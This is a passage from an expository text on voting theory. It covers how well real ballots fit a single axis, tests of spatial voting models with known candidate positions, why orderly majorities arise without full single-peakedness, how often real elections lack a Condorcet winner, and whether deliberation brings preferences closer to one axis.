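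Sui and colleagues chose the axes to fit the same ballots they then counted, and nobody checked whether the axes would fit other voters equally well. The complete ballots were only 13% of those cast in Dublin West and 8% in Dublin North. Including partial ballots raised the share that fit the best single axis to about 6% in each constituency, partly because candidates left off a ballot cannot violate the condition. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the two-axis condition is much weaker and has less predictive power.

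A fairer test would be to choose the axes using half the ballots, count how many of the other half fit, and compare that with how many random ballots fit the same axes.

### A test with known candidate positions

Fixing the candidates' positions in advance makes a spatial model easier to refute. Henry and Mourifié (2011), in *Euclidean Revealed Preferences*, did this for the American elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008. They took the positions from a two-dimensional map based on votes in Congress. The map's first dimension roughly represents economic conservatism, and its second represents social issues. Their voters were survey respondents who had voted for president, senator and representative on the same day.

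These voters chose one candidate in each of three two-way races rather than ranking all six. The geometry is the same as for the three pairs of alternatives above, so wherever the candidates stand, at least one of the eight combinations of votes is impossible for a voter who always chooses the nearer candidate.

Some people did cast such votes. To make the model harder to reject, Henry and Mourifié let voters differ in how much weight they gave each dimension and how they combined the two. Candidates who had never served in Congress had no position on the map, so Henry and Mourifié gave each one whichever local party colleague's position made the fewest votes impossible. They still rejected the model in all three elections at the 99% level.

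The rejection is stronger evidence than a failed exact test, because a few unusual voters would not have produced it. But it applies only to voters who use this particular map, so other positions in the plane might still work. It also relies on assumptions about how the weights vary among voters.

To improve the fit, they added *valence* rather than extra dimensions. Valence is a term for qualities such as competence or charisma that can make a voter choose the more distant candidate. In one version, valence raised or lowered a candidate's appeal by a fixed amount. The smallest amount that made the model compatible with the votes was about a quarter of the average squared distance between candidates of opposing parties. A second version let valence vary continuously, and the required spread fell from 0.12 in 2000 to 0.09 in 2004 and 0.06 in 2008.

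A model with only the economic dimension needed about 50% more variation in valence than a model with both dimensions, so the second dimension seems to matter. But because valence makes a model more flexible, the larger model's fit is weaker evidence than the smaller model's failure.

### Why ballots without an axis rarely produce a cycle

A majority cycle proves that no single axis fits all the ballots, but ballots that fit no single axis usually don't produce a cycle. One reason is that partial agreement on an axis already makes cycles less likely. Richard Niemi showed in 1969 that their likelihood falls as more voters share an axis, and that in a large group it can be low even when many voters don't.

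The case of three alternatives shows how this works. Suppose a share *s* of the voters fit the axis *a b c* and are equally likely to cast any of its four ballots. The rest are equally likely to cast acb or cab, the two ballots that put *b* last. A voter then prefers *b* to *a* with probability

$$\tfrac34\,s,$$

and the same goes for *b* against *c*. If *s* is two thirds, this probability is one half, all six ballots are equally common and the chance of a cycle in a large electorate is the 8.8% of impartial culture. If *s* is any larger, most voters can be expected to prefer *b* to each rival. With 1,001 voters, of whom 75% are expected to fit the axis, the chance of a cycle is below one in 10,000, although about 250 voters do not fit.

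Feld and Grofman argued in the 1980s that voters whose ballots don't fit the axis may also cancel one another out. A ballot and its exact reverse disagree about every pair of alternatives, so removing both changes no majority margin. Only the remaining ballots need an orderly structure.

Suppose 101 voters cast all six rankings of three alternatives:

| Ballot | Votes | Reverse ballot | Votes | Left after cancelling |
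|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 30 | cba | 12 | 18 abc |
| bca | 20 | acb | 8 | 12 bca |
| bac | 23 | cab | 8 | 15 bac |

The full profile fits no axis and is not value-restricted. But if we remove 28 pairs of opposite ballots, none of the remaining 45 ranks *b* last, so they fit the axis *a b c*. Removing these pairs does not change the majority margins. In both profiles, *b* beats *a* by 9 votes and *c* by 45, and *a* beats *c* by 21, so the majority ranking is *bac*.

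Voters as a group can appear to share an axis even if many individual voters' preferences don't fit it. Sui and colleagues mention a line of research by Regenwetter and others that explains the stability of real elections in a similar way, by setting conditions on how common different preferences are rather than ruling out particular ballots.

Spatial models with many dimensions can have the same property. *Map of Elections* (2024) reports on 480 computer-generated elections with 100 candidates each, of which 264 have a Condorcet winner. Only one of those 264 came from impartial culture, but almost all the elections with voters and candidates spread through a cube of 3, 5, 10 or even 20 dimensions have a Condorcet winner. Voters in a cube lie roughly evenly around its centre, so a majority tends to prefer whichever of two candidates is closer to the centre. When the points lie on a circle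 or the surface of a sphere, nobody is near the centre and the strongest candidates do much worse, so the arrangement of the voters can matter more than the number of dimensions.

### How often real elections have no majority winner

Elkind and colleagues list five studies, published between 1970 and 1998, that suggest majority cycles are rare in real elections. Much larger collections of ranked ballots are now available. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted how many elections in four of them had a Condorcet winner:

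| Collection | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average number of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1998–2024 | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 |
| Scottish councils, mostly 2012–2022 | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 |
| Australian states, 2015–2023 | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 (polls with a winner) |

In the first three collections, only 16 of 1,936 elections (0.8%) had no Condorcet winner. Under impartial culture, about 25% of large elections with five candidates would have none, and 37% of those with seven. Real ballots are much more orderly than random ones, even though they almost never pass an exact test.

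The online polls differ partly because they are small. Those with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots on average, and two leading options can easily tie in a small group, so a poll without a winner need not contain a cycle. An election with a winner can also have a cycle among the candidates below the winner, which these figures do not count. In political elections, many voters leave some candidates unranked, so the result of a close comparison may depend on how one interprets the missing rankings.

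Both American exceptions were cycles of three candidates:

| Election | First result | Second result | Third result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis council, Ward 2, 2021 | Arab beat Gordon by 225 | Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 | Worlobah beat Arab by 15 |
| Oakland school board, District 4, 2022 | Resnick beat Manigo by 557 | Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 | Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46 |

Each cycle depended on one close head-to-head result. About 10,000 people voted in Minneapolis, and if eight of them had ranked Arab above Worlobah instead of below, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In Oakland, 24 similar changes would have made Hutchinson the Condorcet winner.

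A voting rule can fail to elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would beat every rival head to head. In Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, Nick Begich would have beaten either rival head to head, but he had the fewest first-place votes and was eliminated in the first round. Todd and Volić found another case in Burlington, Vermont, where Andy Montroll was the Condorcet winner of the 2009 mayoral election but lost.

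### Whether discussion brings voters closer to an axis

Some political theorists hope that discussion can prevent cycles. People who discuss a question may come to agree on what is at issue, even if they still disagree about the answer. If they then see the options along the same dimension, their preferences should become closer to single-peaked.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013) tested this in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using data from Deliberative Polls. In these polls, a random sample of people answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing material, discusses the issue in moderated small groups, questions experts and then answers the same questionnaire again. For each issue, they compared the largest share of participants who fitted one axis before and after the event.

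The share tended to rise, and it rose more on issues that had received little public attention and among participants who seemed to have deliberated effectively. People did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so the change was not simply a move towards consensus.

It takes some care to interpret the size of such a rise. With three options, the share can never be below two thirds. At least one option is last on no more than a third of the ballots, and putting that option in the middle gives an axis that fits everyone else. In general, the lowest possible share for *m* options is

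$$\frac{2^{m-1}}{m!},$$

which is 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five. A share of 70% therefore means almost no structure with three options but a good deal with five.

Comparing the same people before and after the event also cannot show which part of it produced the change. The briefing material may present the options along one dimension, and participants may learn that order by reading, without any discussion. A poll with moderators and balanced information is also quite unlike most political argument.

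The effect may depend on how people discuss. In computer simulations by Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), deliberation among participants with a strong bias towards their own opinions tended to create cyclic majorities instead of removing them.

Even where discussion brings people closer to an axis, it may prevent few cycles. Under the assumptions of the example with three alternatives, a group of 301 people has less than a 3% chance of a cycle when 75% of them are expected to fit an axis, so raising that share to 85% could lower the chance by less than three percentage points.
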